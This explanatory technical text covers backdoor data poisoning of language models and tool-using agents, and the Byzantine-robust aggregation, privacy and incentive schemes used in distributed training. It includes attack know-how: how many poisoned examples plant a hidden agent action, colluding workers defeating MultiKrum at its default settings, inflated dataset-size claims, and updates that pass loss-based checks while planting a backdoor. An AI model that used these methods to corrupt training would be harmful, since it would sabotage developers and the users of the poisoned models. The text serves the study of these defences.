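The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in a tool-using agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. An attacker with nearly half the data can therefore fail for lack of examples. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about very large datasets.

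Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole process on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set and used only clean data afterwards, and the backdoor survived. In the largest model, the harmful action appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. Some attacks still succeeded at a poison rate of 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens, about as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

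### Why a small average error can hide a backdoor

All of this is consistent with the theorems about corrupt fractions. At a corrupt fraction of 0.00016%, the unavoidable error in a mean is about 0.0013s, even if only the variance is known. But the theorems bound an average over honest data, and a backdoor changes the model's behaviour on inputs that honest data rarely contain. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million and the loss on that input rises by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001.

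In a toy model, clean data can fail to counteract poisoned data. Suppose one parameter, w, affects the output only when the trigger is present. The gradient with respect to w is zero on every clean example. Each poisoned example moves w a little further, and the clean examples never move it back. The final value of w then depends on how many poisoned examples the model has seen, whatever their share. The honest loss is flat in this direction, so a theorem that guarantees convergence to a stationary point, or even to a minimum, does not constrain w.

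In a real network, no parameter is reserved for the trigger, so clean training has some effect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a slightly richer model, a single neuron that can learn which feature to respond to. As the poisoned share of the data falls, the backdoor needs a stronger trigger. The required strength grows as the inverse fourth root of the share, rather than the inverse square root, as it would if the neuron could not learn its feature. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same and the dataset becomes 20 times larger, the trigger must be 2.1 times as strong instead of 4.5 times. The paper offers this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed, though in its model the share still matters somewhat.

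Such an attack is hard to detect from average loss. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), random corruption raises a model's prediction error on clean text roughly as a power of the poison rate, so the damage shrinks as the rate falls. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, versus 58.3% for the clean model.

Robust aggregation is unlikely to remove the influence of poisoned web documents. Developers normally shuffle documents across all the machines, and each machine averages the gradients of many documents. If one document in a mini-batch of 1,000 is poisoned and its gradient has ordinary length, it shifts the machine's average by about a thousandth of that length, while sampling noise shifts it by about a thirtieth. A rule strict enough to remove such a small effect would probably also remove facts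 that appear in only a few hundred clean documents.

### How many devices an attacker can control

Many experiments on robust aggregation make 10 to 40% of the workers Byzantine. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that such shares are unrealistic for federated learning on phones, where an attacker would have to take over millions of devices. They estimated that an attacker could plausibly control at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for attacks that alter the updates directly. At these levels, simple defences such as a limit on the length of each update made attacks on overall accuracy largely ineffective.

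Plain averaging is unsafe even when very few devices are malicious. Suppose 0.1% of all devices are malicious and the server picks 50 at random in each round. About one round in 20 then includes at least one attacker, and a single attacker can move the model anywhere if the server doesn't limit the updates. When the malicious share is larger, a random sample can also exceed a bound that holds for the whole population. If 10% of the devices are malicious and the server picks 20, more than four of them will be malicious in about 4% of rounds.

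The estimate of the corrupt fraction depends on how hard it is to join the training. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out that fake accounts are easy to create on many web platforms, and that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019. This figure doesn't give the share of attackers in any training run, because a company can require a genuine phone or an established account. But where fake accounts can join, an attacker doesn't need to hack real phones. Companies and political groups also have reasons to influence a recommendation system through real accounts.

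The estimate also covers only phones. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the workers. A small corrupt share is reassuring mainly against attacks on overall accuracy, since a backdoor may need only a few hundred poisoned examples.

### Fake identities and a wrong guess of f

The bound on f limits the number of corrupt identities rather than the attacker's money or machines. If 900 honest workers take part, an attacker who registers 100 names controls 10% of the vectors, and one who registers 900 controls half, at which point no aggregation rule can help. Registering many names in this way is called a Sybil attack. An assumption about f is therefore partly an assumption about registration, and it is plausible only if each identity requires something the attacker cannot easily obtain in bulk, such as a verified legal identity, real computation or a deposit.

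Most rules also require the server to specify f. Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments with direct gradient attacks show what happens when the server's guess is too low. They set MultiKrum to withstand 10% malicious gradients on CIFAR-10 and varied the true share. The table gives the best accuracy reached, in percent.

| Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | 65.1 | 63.2 | 33.7 | 10.1 |
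| Perpendicular direction | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 10.0 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 41.7 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

The rule held up well below its limit against the first two attacks and failed completely above it. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* did severe damage even when the assumed bound on the corrupt fraction was correct.

Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and some will use their software's default settings. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), part of a framework for federated learning, the number of malicious workers defaults to zero and the number of selected vectors to one. With these defaults, the rule is Krum with f = 0, and each vector's score leaves out only the distance to the vector farthest from it.

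Three colluders can defeat this setting. Suppose the five honest workers send their usual numbers, from 0.6 to 1.4, and the colluders send −1, −11.1 and −1,000. The scores of the other vectors all leave out −1,000. The −11.1 then acts as a decoy, as in the attack on the rule that preceded Krum, so the server outputs −1. The same attack works against any number of honest workers if the decoys are far enough away.

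When a user selects several vectors, the code by default weights them by the number of examples each worker reports. A colluder whose vector is selected could report an enormous dataset and receive nearly all the weight. In the earlier example with two copies of 1.4, MultiKrum's output would rise from 1.26 to about 1.4. Overestimating f avoids these failures but reduces accuracy.

### The conflict with privacy

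In federated learning, attackers can sometimes reconstruct users' training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but the server then cannot compute a median or the distances between workers. Bucketing is a compromise that needs only the sum for each group but lowers the breakdown point.

The other common protection is differential privacy. Each worker adds random noise to its gradient, so that nobody can reliably tell from its messages whether a particular record was in its data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation in each coordinate of

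2C · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / (m · p)

Here C is the maximum length of one data point's gradient, T is the number of rounds, and p is the permitted privacy loss, so a smaller p means stronger privacy. The guarantee may fail with a small probability δ.

Suppose C = 1, each worker has 1,000 data points, training lasts 1,000 rounds, p = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise in each coordinate is then about 0.3. With a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 300, although no honest gradient is longer than 1 before the noise is added. A Byzantine worker can therefore send a vector 300 times as long as any true gradient without its length looking unusual. Earlier work proved that robustness, privacy and accuracy conflict. A method that is both robust and private in this way has an additional training error that neither requirement causes alone.

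More noise widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data when privacy is weak, because the robust rule lets attackers exploit the wider spread that the noise creates. When privacy is strong, more noise narrows the gap, because the worst attack on generalization depends on detecting that a single honest example has changed, and enough noise hides the change. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model performs well, since a model that learns almost nothing also has a small gap.

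Another approach is to add noise after aggregation, where much less is needed, and to use cryptography so that nobody sees the individual updates. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, do this for the coordinate-wise median, without a server. Sorting encrypted numbers is very slow, so their protocol finds the median by counting:

1. It starts with a range that contains all permitted values and takes the midpoint.
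2. Each participant secretly answers 1 if its value is at most the midpoint, and 0 otherwise.
3. Small committees add up the answers without seeing them, and add noise to the total.
4. If the total is more than half the number of participants, the median lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. The protocol repeats the steps with that half.

For a range from −16 to 16 and a precision of 0.01, this takes 12 counts per coordinate. A Byzantine participant can change each count by at most one, because the committees replace any answer other than 0 or 1 with 0. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of the participants be Byzantine, a limit that comes from the cryptography and the committees rather than from the median. In tests with up to a million participants, the heaviest communication load on any participant was nearly a thousand times smaller than with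 the closest alternative.

The noise also matters less when there are many participants. If the privacy budget for one coordinate is 1 in the paper's units, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is negligible with a million participants but would make the counts useless with seven. If the same budget covers a million coordinates, the standard deviation rises to about 2,400, which is still only 0.24% of a million. Many training rounds would raise it further. The result is still a coordinate-wise median, with the √d loss in the worst case.

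### Training without a server

Without a server, a worker can send different gradients to different peers, like the traitors in the Byzantine generals' problem. Honest workers may then filter different sets of gradients and end up with different models.

Rules such as MultiKrum can amplify rounding errors. If two candidate vectors have almost the same score, a rounding error can decide which one a machine selects. When the rule averages five selected vectors, swapping one for another that differs by 1 in some coordinate changes the average in that coordinate by 0.2, however small the rounding error.

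*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proposes a way for machines to agree without voting. Each worker signs its gradient, and the machines share all signed gradients with each other. Two different gradients signed by the same worker for the same round prove that the worker cheated, and anyone can check this proof and permanently exclude the worker. Two machines that have received the same gradients and proofs get identical results because they compute MultiKrum in exact integer arithmetic. A prototype with ten machines, three of them Byzantine, passed all 16 of its consistency tests.

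The guarantee covers agreement but not accuracy, so only MultiKrum limits the harm from a plausible but harmful gradient. The guarantee also applies to a single round, and a machine that has not yet received everything may still compute a different result. Most importantly, the method relies on a system of verified identities to protect against fake ones, so it suits a group of known organizations better than a network that anyone can join.

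### Checks and payments in open networks

Open networks for training language models have to deal with fake identities directly, and several rely on checking each contribution. The Covenant-72B training run used Gauntlet, which is described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). In Gauntlet, a validator measures the loss before and after applying a participant's update, much as Zeno does, and keeps a rating of each participant over time. The network pays participants in tokens according to these ratings. It also checks that they do separate computations, so someone who registers 100 names has to do the work for each one and cannot collect 100 payments by sending the same update 100 times.

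In the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, untrusted participants were limited to generating answers to problems, and the system checked that they had used the right model. SENTINEL deals with networks in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The server can't take a median of these results because they are not estimates of the same gradient, so SENTINEL compares them with running averages of earlier ones.

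Some networks also require a deposit, which a participant loses if a check exposes cheating. If the deposit is $1,000 and checks catch one cheat in ten, cheating costs $100 on average. That deters a participant who wants to save $20 of computing, but not someone to whom a backdoor is worth thousands. Scoring updates by their effect on ordinary loss does not solve this problem, because an update can lower the loss on the validator's data and also plant a backdoor. The network would pay for such an update in full.
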